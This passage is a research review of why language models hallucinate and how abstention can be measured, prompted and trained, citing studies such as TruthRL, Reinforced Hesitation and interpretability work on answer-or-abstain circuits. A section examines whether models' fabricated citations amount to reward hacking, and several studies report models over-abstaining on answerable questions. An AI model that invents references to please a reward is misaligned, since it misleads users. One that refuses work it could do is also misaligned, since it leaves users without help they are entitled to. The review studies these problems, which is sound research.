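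Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. In their view, a transformer only continues patterns of words and has no representation of what it knows, so it produces plausible fiction where its training data is sparse. They say rewards can teach it to write "I don't know", but not to recognize when that is appropriate. As evidence, they cite their earlier experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. They report that it prevented every false answer.

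The Oracle experiments show that an external check can work where a suitable store of facts exists, but not that other methods must fail. The rebuttal also overstates the disagreement about base models, since Kalai and colleagues' theorem already implies that these will make errors, whatever their architecture. The dispute is about what further training can do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanied the preprint, answers the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that models can abstain when uncertain. That reply works only if something inside the model distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't, which has to be tested by experiment.

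Search tools leave a model with fewer gaps in its knowledge, so it needs to guess less often. But when a search finds nothing useful, a binary test still rewards guessing over abstaining.

### A preference for confident answers

People may also reward guessing. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research in which the people who judge the answers often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, a bias that the reward model then inherits. In an essay on ScienceAlert, the mathematician Wei Xing writes that users want confident answers to every question and that companies have little reason to disappoint them. Xing offers this as an opinion, without data on users.

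Human feedback can also make models more truthful. The preprint cites several studies in which feedback reduced errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes its overall effect on hallucination as still debated.

The most detailed recent evidence concerns invented references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models, including base models and versions of them at later stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised fabrication in the later versions but lowered it in the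 base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length was not the only cause.

Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, but not on whether the cited works existed. It rated the later versions' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A careless human judge might do the same, but the study didn't include any.

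One result counts against the incentive explanation. Naboulsi predicted before collecting data that later training would increase fabrication most on the questions most likely to prompt it, and this did not happen. The other results also have a simpler explanation, which is that later training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that tries to supply the references a user requests will invent some. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible cause but not a proven one. Proving it would take an experiment that changes only the reward during training.

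### Circuits for answering and abstaining

Researchers can also look inside a model for signals that separate answerable questions from the rest. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traces how they affect one another. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. When a question mentions something familiar to the model, "known entity" features suppress this default.

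The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess.

The same fault can occur naturally when the model recognizes a name but has little information about the person. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default, even though the model did not have the answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. One intervention also did not work as expected, because activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

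Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They used three sets of 1,000 questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. Just before each model produced its first token, they took its score for the most likely token that would not begin an abstention and subtracted its score for the most likely token that would. They call the difference the commit-abstain margin, and a positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

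This margin carries information about whether a question has an answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time, against 50% by chance. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. These results are hard to reconcile with Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer has no internal basis for abstaining. The basis exists, but it is imperfect and does not always determine the output.

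To find which components of the network were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They first tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. Components whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed shut despite pressure to open promote abstention. A median of 5.2% of components met either test. Those that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, so a preference for answering builds up first, and the components that promote abstention often act too late to reverse it.

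Amplifying the components confirmed their roles. These are averages over the ten models for amplification by a factor of up to 3:

| Intervention | Abstained on answerable questions | Answered unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify components that promote answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify components that promote abstention | 41.5% | 19.7% |

At this strength, each intervention reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. When the amplification was much stronger, multiplying the answering components by 10 almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but multiplying the abstention components by as much as 1,000 did not stop the models from answering unanswerable ones.

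Removing the abstention components made the models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the components that promote answering. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the answering components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, so "promotes answering" only partly describes what they do.

A small classifier trained on the activity of these components made better decisions than the models did by themselves. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins, and it cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier trained on randomly chosen components reached only about 69%, so the choice of components mattered. The best existing detector, which uses a model's internal activity more broadly, was only about two points worse than the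 first classifier.

Anthropic found that abstention is the default, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that the push towards answering comes first. These findings need not conflict, since the studies used different models and methods, and an unfamiliar name is a different problem from a question with no answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found to require a different signal. All ten models in the Nguyen study had been trained further after pre-training, so the experiments cannot show whether the early push towards answering comes from pre-training or from the rewards used afterwards. Running the same analysis on the base versions would help separate the two.

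## Whether models respond to stated stakes

A developer who can't retrain a model can still tell it how bad a wrong answer would be. If the model then followed the threshold rule, the same model could be more cautious with questions about medication than with questions about films. Several groups have tested this by keeping the questions fixed, varying the payoffs stated in the prompt and counting the abstentions.

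How much the abstention rate should change depends on the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answers to 40 questions, 80% sure on another 30 and 40% sure on the last 30. It should abstain on 30 questions at λ = 1, on 60 at λ = 9 and on all 100 at λ = 99. A model that is 99% sure of every answer should answer every question at both λ = 1 and λ = 9, so a flat abstention rate is not always a mistake. However, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that if the stakes do not alter the model's confidence, the rule excludes both a rise in coverage as the threshold rises and answering a question at a higher threshold after abstaining on it at a lower one.

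### Exam questions and a gambling task

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA, using six pairs of payoffs for correct and wrong answers. Abstaining always earned 0. The prompt listed the points for all three outcomes and told the model to score as high as possible. The model could reply with one of four letters or with N to abstain.

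They also gave the models a pure gambling task with the same payoffs. One of four identical boxes holds a prize, and the model can open a box or decline. The table's last column gives the range across the three models for this task.

| Points if correct / wrong | Threshold | GPT-4o abstained | Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained | Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained | Declined to open a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
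| 0 / −1 | 1 | 7% | 42% | 6% | 93–99% |
| 1 / −8 | 0.89 | 6% | 22% | 5% | 97–100% |
| 1 / −4 | 0.80 | 4% | 16% | 4% | 98–100% |
| 4 / −1 | 0.20 | 4% | 6% | 5% | 2–8% |
| 8 / −1 | 0.11 | 3% | 6% | 3% | 0–5% |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the models should never abstain in the last three rows. They should always abstain in the first row, because a correct answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point. On GPQA, the abstention rates changed in the right direction, but by far too little. GPT-4o and Gemini answered more than 90% of the questions even when answering could only lose them points. At a penalty of 8, answering is worthwhile only if the answer has at least an 89% chance of being correct, but the models' scores without an option to abstain imply that they got only 52–57% of the questions right.

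The models might have been unable to calculate expected values, or might not have done so. Wu and colleagues read 100 sampled responses to the exam questions and found an expected-value calculation in only four, all correct; the rest relied on intuition. One response gave a confidence of 95% but treated the 8-point penalty as outweighing the 1-point gain, although answering was worth 0.55 points on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 8). In the gambling task, 95 of 100 sampled responses included the calculation, and the models' decisions were close to ideal.

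*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* concludes that the models can do each part of the job but don't combine the parts unprompted. The gambling task is also easier because it fixes the chance of success at one in four, so the model doesn't have to estimate its confidence. An overconfident model could handle the gambling task perfectly and still answer too many exam questions, even if it did the arithmetic every time. The contrast in abstention rates therefore doesn't prove the paper's conclusion, and the count of four in 100 is better evidence that the models were not applying the rule.

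### Penalties up to 100

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked each model for its answer and its confidence, to compare its decisions with its stated confidence. They used their RiskEval framework to vary the error penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions were the Diamond subset of GPQA, 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 128 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

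They used two measures of whether a model follows the rule. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model does what the rule prescribes for its stated confidence c. Regret is the number of points a wrong decision loses on average if c is accurate, which equals (1 + λ) × |c − t|. For example, a model that answers with 80% confidence at λ = 19 would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 19 = −3 on average, while abstaining would score 0. The formula gives the same loss, 20 × |0.80 − 0.95| = 3. Dividing regret by 1 + λ gives the distance between the confidence and the threshold, here 0.15, which can be compared across penalties.

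The abstention rate and the stated confidence hardly changed between the lowest penalty and the highest. On Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5 and then fell sharply. The high consistency at lower penalties is probably a coincidence. Most of the models stated an average confidence of 75% or more on Humanity's Last Exam, and the threshold at a penalty of 5 is 83%, so a model that answers everything will often match the rule. At a penalty of 10 the threshold rises to 91%, and answering everything mostly violates the rule.

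A high consistency score is not always a good sign, because a model that answers nearly everything will look more consistent if it exaggerates its confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.62 for consistency and GPT-5-nano scored 0.19. Gemini's average stated confidence was 85%, far above its accuracy, while GPT-5-nano's was 51%. On GSM8K there was little to detect, because most of the models got nearly all the problems right and were justified in answering even at fairly high penalties.

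Wang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding, and to abstain if it was too low. This made almost no difference.

### Stating the threshold itself

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are test questions that include the scoring rules for correct answers, errors and abstentions. In their prompt, they tell the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t, and that an abstention earns t points. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. At t = 0.75, the general formula gives a threshold of (0.75 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.75, so a model should make the same decisions as it would with payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −3 for an error and 0 for an abstention.

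"Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations" tested four frontier models at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The notes to its code specify the full SimpleQA set. As Moon summarizes the results, all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 each scored less than it would have by abstaining every time. The models were still overconfident, since fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at 0.75 must have been correct, and fewer than 90% at 0.9.

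Moon also cites a test by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. GPT-4o, however, abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. Overconfidence cannot explain that error, because it would make the model abstain too little.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* proposes that leaderboards report scores across a range of thresholds, so that readers could see how serious an error has to be before a given model is no longer worth consulting.

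### Why RiskEval found almost no response

One possible reason is the prompt. RiskEval asked the model for its "best answer" and, in the basic form of its prompt, mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule. It never gave the threshold, so the model had to derive it from the penalty. Wu and colleagues listed abstaining as one of two numbered choices, and Kalai and colleagues told the model when to abstain. Other prompts describe the stakes in words. For example, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tells the model, in a prompt used with images, that the user will go to prison over a mistake.

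Moon tested the effect of wording by changing the prompt and the threshold separately. The main subjects were 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of training. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' rule both as written and with an extra line, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions:

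| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while increasing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 did not raise it at all. Other wording changes also had large effects. Permitting the model to abstain, with no threshold, led to 55% abstention, and two paraphrases of the same rule led to 35% and 10%. A tester who compared only the two rows at t = 0.75 might conclude that the extra line had made the models follow the rule.

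The flat abstention rate of about 92% could be justified if the models gave nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. That estimate would not be unreasonable for OLMo 3, since only 32% of its answers to the questions concerned were correct. But without the extra line, abstention fell as the threshold rose, which the rule excludes. On an average of 13.5% of the questions, the models also abstained at one threshold and answered at a higher one.

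Moon then removed the need to estimate confidence. Each prompt included the model's own answer and the probability that it was correct, and the model had to decide whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. When the prompt described the same choice without an actual question, the average rose to 0.18. The exam and the boxes differed in a similar way, though the response here was much weaker. The low averages suggest that poor confidence estimates are not the only problem, at least for models this small. But for some of these models, their own assessment of the answer affected the decision about as much as the stated probability did, so the test did not fully isolate the decision.

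The choice of models probably matters too. RiskEval's closed models were all smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas Kalai and colleagues tested frontier models. Moon provides a closer comparison by using Kalai and colleagues' wording in a run on SimpleQA Verified, a revised selection of SimpleQA questions. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, the four finished models in that run also scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, but none abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. With the same rule and similar questions, the stronger models responded to the threshold and the small ones did not. However, size alone did not produce a response. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when Moon supplied the probability, but with the extra line in the prompt, their abstention on ordinary questions rose by only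 about 3 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9. In work on Reinforced Hesitation, a training method that Moon cites, a model also responded only weakly to penalties in its prompt.

No published test of this kind seems to cover the frontier models released since mid-2026. The newest model in RiskEval is from December 2025. Moon's study appeared in November 2026 but used only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Today's best models may respond much better to stated stakes.

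The tasks also differed. GSM8K gave RiskEval's models little reason to abstain, and GPQA is multiple choice, so they could always pick a letter. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, and a model may abstain more readily when a question contains an unfamiliar name than after a long calculation has produced a number. This explanation is a guess, because RiskEval did not test SimpleQA. It used the same prompts for all three of its question sets and found almost no response to the stated stakes on any of them.

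### A reward for abstaining

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstentions as well as penalising errors. Under its standard prompt, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so answering scores better on average only when the chance of being correct is above (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7. The prompt also requires a confidence score and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstains, it must add its best guess, which lets the researchers count over-abstentions.

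GPT-5 mini answered 84.8% of the 14,267 factual questions in PopQA, many about obscure subjects, when the prompt gave payoffs only for correct and wrong answers. Adding the 0.4-point reward for abstaining lowered coverage to 68.9% and selective risk from 48.6% to 41.8%. Adding the five principles lowered them further, to 56.4% and 35.5%. Most of the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers, but the model also answered fewer of the questions it could get right, 81% instead of 96%.

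The size of the payoffs mattered much less. The following results are for the version without the five principles:

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | above 1 | 78% | 68% |

Increasing the penalty a hundredfold had practically no effect, though it should have made the model abstain on almost every question. The 40-point reward for abstaining had a large effect, but it should have been larger. The reward made an abstention worth 40 correct answers, so the model should have abstained even when it was certain, yet it still gave 68% of the correct answers it had.

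More moderate changes produced the same pattern. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, but coverage fell only from 68.8% to 64.8%. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than the size of the reward. This would reconcile I-CALM's results with Moon's own, in which the threshold is also the reward for abstaining and raising it had no effect.

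The full I-CALM prompt makes GPT-5 mini more cautious, but not cautious enough for the stated payoffs. The model got 64.5% of its answers right, below the 70% threshold, and scored about 4,823 points, while abstaining on every question would have earned 5,707. With a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, the threshold is 60%. The model then got 63.3% of its answers right and scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. An operator could still use such a prompt to reduce errors, but would have to measure the resulting error rate instead of inferring it from the payoffs.

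### Separating confidence from the decision

Another approach is to stop asking the model to do everything at once. Wu and colleagues split the task into three calls to the same model. The first call asks only for an answer. The second shows the model that answer and asks how confident it is. The third supplies the question, the answer, the confidence and the payoffs, and asks whether to submit the answer or abstain. They compared this with simpler prompts, including one that listed all three steps together. These are average scores per question for six models at a penalty of 8, on MMLU (a broad academic exam), MedQA (medical licensing questions) and GPQA:

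| Method | MMLU | MedQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payoffs or option to abstain | −0.41 | −0.62 | −3.66 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 |
| Three separate calls | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 |

Stating the payoffs helped a little, and separating the calls helped much more. Listing the steps in one prompt did not help consistently. With separate calls, GPT-4o did best, scoring 0.33 on MMLU and 0.48 on MedQA. On GPQA, even GPT-4o scored −0.05, slightly worse than abstaining every time. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did better on GPQA with separate calls. Separate calls cost more and take longer, and they don't help when the penalty for errors is small, since the best policy is then to answer everything.

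The third step doesn't need a language model, because a program can apply the threshold once it has the stated confidence and the penalty. Wang and colleagues calculated what their models would have scored if a program had done this. The table gives some of the results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + λ, so a wrong answer loses between 0.91 and 0.99 and a correct one gains at most 0.09.

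| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

Enforcing the rule improved all ten models' scores, but they all still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. The rule would have been right if the models' stated confidence had been accurate, but it was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average, which put many of its wrong answers above the threshold. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0, largely because it seldom stated enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the program withheld almost all its answers.

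The same method worked better where confidence was more accurate. On GPQA, over the same penalties, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from −0.063 to 0.007 and GPT-5-mini's from −0.181 to 0.007. These gains are small partly because a correct answer adds little on this scale. When confidence is too low, enforcing the rule withholds correct answers. GPT-5-nano got nearly all the GSM8K problems right but stated an average confidence of 81%, so enforcing the rule lowered its score slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002.

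Having a program decide when to abstain does not always work better than leaving the decision to the model. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with a simple cut-off on stated confidence, set so that both methods answered the same share of PopQA questions. For GPT-5 mini, selective risk was lower with the cut-off (32.3%) than with I-CALM (35.5%). For Llama 3 8B, it was lower with I-CALM (51.5%) than with the cut-off (57.1%), and for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the two were about equal. The prompts that produced the confidence scores also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who decides.

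If the confidence scores are systematically wrong, an operator can correct them before applying the threshold. Moon asked each of the 12 small model versions, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and used the probability it gave to "correct" as a raw score. Moon then used questions with known answers to measure how often answers at each score level were correct. A program that applied thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 to the corrected scores answered 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were correct. Coverage fell as the threshold rose, which had not happened when the models applied the thresholds themselves.

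How well the correction works depends on the questions it is learned from. Moon derived those figures from questions in the same datasets as the test. When the correction came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, the program answered 29% of them at a threshold of 0.75 and scored lower than if it had always abstained. With the datasets swapped, it was too cautious. An operator who calibrates on well-known facts and then receives questions about obscure ones will therefore let through too many errors.

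## Filtering answers or training the model to abstain

In Moon's experiment, a program filtered the model's answers by applying thresholds to corrected confidence scores. This is an example of selective answering, which leaves the model unchanged. Abstention training instead changes the model so that it abstains without a separate filter.

### Confidence estimators

Stated confidence is only one possible score. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 estimators on medical consultations alone. These are the main types:

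| Estimator | What it needs | Extra inference per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or a short second call |
| Judgement of correctness | Probabilities of two tokens | One short call |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more complete answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Several more complete answers, plus comparisons of their meaning |
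| Probe | The model's internal activity and a set of graded answers | Less than generating one token |

**Token probability** scores an answer using probabilities the model has already computed. Zhang and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, leaving out any reasoning before it. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the average is about −0.51, equivalent to a probability of 0.6 per token. The score depends partly on wording, since a model that gives a date a high probability may split that probability between "4 July" and "July 4th". In a reasoning model, the answer may repeat the conclusion of the reasoning, so its tokens can be highly probable even if the reasoning is wrong.

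**Stated confidence** works with any model that can answer questions, but it may not measure correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, stated confidence favoured the right one 51–68% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the rating scale, where chance is 50%. Token probabilities did so 62–80% of the time. Stated confidence was usually much better at predicting whether the model would choose to show its answer. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100, so a threshold could separate very few of them from the rest.

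Filtering answers by a model's stated confidence can still remove some errors. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5.5, list the information a question required and rate their confidence in each item. The system answered only if the average rating reached a threshold. The method took three calls per question. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, a threshold of 0.9 reduced wrong answers from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and the system answered 87.6% of the questions. At thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, it answered about 94%. Şenol classed only 31% of the abstentions at 0.9 as correct and the rest as lost value. Abstaining at random would have been correct about 13% of the time.

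**A judgement of correctness** comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.75. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this score with average token probability in small models. On difficult school science questions, it raised the share of pairs of right and wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B ranked correctly from 56% to 89%. On questions about misconceptions, Qwen's share rose only from 59% to 67%, and TinyLlama's fell from 56% to 36%, which means it usually scored wrong answers above right ones. A model that has absorbed a misconception is likely to repeat it when checking its work. Changing the wording of the check moved one model from 55% to 62%.

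**Agreement among samples** is the share of a model's answers to the same question that match. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses four samples for most questions and 32 for problems from a mathematics competition. It also combines agreement with stated confidence by averaging the confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), such combinations can help with overconfidence, which prompting alone does not consistently remove.

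**Semantic entropy** measures disagreement in meaning instead of wording. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If p is the share of samples in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups. Suppose a system asks a model ten times where a composer died, and six answers mean Vienna, three Salzburg and one Graz. The entropy is about 0.90, compared with 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Each question gets a single score, so it is the same whether the system is about to answer "Vienna" or "Graz". Like simple agreement, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats, such as always giving the same date for a third Nobel Prize when asked about Marie Curie, who won only two.

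**A probe** is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Zhang and colleagues had each model answer questions with known answers, recorded its activity at the last token of each response and fitted a logistic regression to predict which responses were correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that errors in Mistral-7B were easiest to detect at the tokens that contain the answer. According to *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), running a probe takes less compute than generating one token. However, the operator needs access to the model's internals and a supply of graded answers, and must refit the probe whenever the model changes. A probe fitted to one kind of question may also fail on another, as Moon's corrections did.

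### Learning from examples of "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), an early form of abstention training, had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. It then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In another version, an expression of uncertainty replaced the answer to each question the model got wrong.

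The early results were mixed. On factual questions about unfamiliar topics, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 for ranking right answers above wrong ones after R-Tuning, up from 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B's score was lower with R-Tuning, at 74.6 compared with 78.1.

The labels record what the model could answer before training, so they become outdated as it learns. The model may also learn to abstain too widely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned a model on factual questions, using "I don't know" as the label for every question where all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, whereas the original model had solved 83.0%.

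### Rewards for three outcomes

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring the answers the model gives during training. TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' own method, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which are the payoffs of the threshold rule at λ = 1. It uses GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces each response according to its advantage. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

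Suppose the model responds to a question four times:

- With three wrong answers and one abstention, the average reward is −0.75. The abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so training encourages abstaining.
- With two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.90, the abstention −0.30 and the wrong answer −1.51, so training encourages answering.

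More generally, abstention has a positive advantage when a group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, which matches the 50% threshold at λ = 1. With only two reward levels, all four responses in the first group would receive the same reward.

Wei and colleagues used TruthRL to train Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from CRAG, and supplied it with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% of test questions to 19.4%, while correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The same training with only two reward levels produced more correct answers (60.3%) but also about twice as many wrong ones (39.5%), because the model had almost stopped abstaining. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time. It also kept its mathematical ability, solving 84.6% of the GSM8K problems.

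### Models trained at different penalties

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) proposes Reinforced Hesitation, a method that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. The developer chooses the penalty λ.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out who is who from their statements about one another. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven people, changing essentially only the penalty. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained, and about 84% of its answers were correct. Accuracy on answered puzzles rose to 95% with a penalty of λ = 1, 97% at λ = 2 and over 99% at λ = 10. The λ = 1 model abstained selectively, on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones.

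Training with different penalties produced models suited to different stakes. When testing deducted 20 points for a wrong answer, the model trained without a penalty averaged −2.36 points per puzzle, while the model trained with a penalty of λ = 10 averaged 0.56. But the model trained with λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle.

Mohamadi and colleagues also combined the models in a cascade. The λ = 10 model gets each puzzle first, and if it abstains, the puzzle passes to the models trained at 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn until one answers. The cascade solved 88.1% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 calls. Because the last model hardly ever abstains, 11.5% of the puzzles still received wrong answers, so the cascade would score below zero at a penalty of 9. An operator for whom errors are serious could leave out the last model. In a similar cascade on harder mathematics problems, leaving it out reduced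 wrong answers from 10.0% to 6.9% and correct ones from 90.0% to 88.5%.

Another option is to ask one model the same question again whenever it abstains. With up to 64 attempts, the λ = 1 model's correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, but its wrong answers also rose, from at most 3% to about 7%. Repeated attempts undo some of the caution that training produced, because a single overconfident attempt is enough to produce a wrong answer.

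### Why trained answer rates collapse

In other experiments, changing the rewards affected the models' behaviour less predictably. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, although it should have fallen substantially as the threshold rose. Wei and colleagues had found a wider range using the same three rewards with retrieved documents, with abstention rising from 15.4% to 33.7%.

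Changing the reward for abstaining can also move a small model from never abstaining to always abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of −1 for wrong answers. The model never abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, abstained on 78% of questions when it was 0, and on all of them when it was 0.3. They tested on only about 100 questions, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance. On open-ended mathematics, the same model never learned to abstain through reinforcement learning alone. Before training, it had said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce.

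Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can come to abstain on everything. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, controlled by an internal score v through a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If an answer has a probability q of being correct, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average. The expected reward is then a × m, and it changes with v at the rate

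a(1 − a) × m

When m is negative, training lowers v and the model answers less often. Because one network handles all questions, training on questions it gets wrong can also lower v for questions it gets right. If each question had its own v, the model would learn to abstain only where answering loses points. Suppose λ = 9 and half of all answers are correct. Answering every question earns an average of −4 points per question, while abstaining on every question earns 0. The average reward therefore rises steadily as the model collapses toward abstaining on everything, and a developer who tracks only that average will see an improvement.

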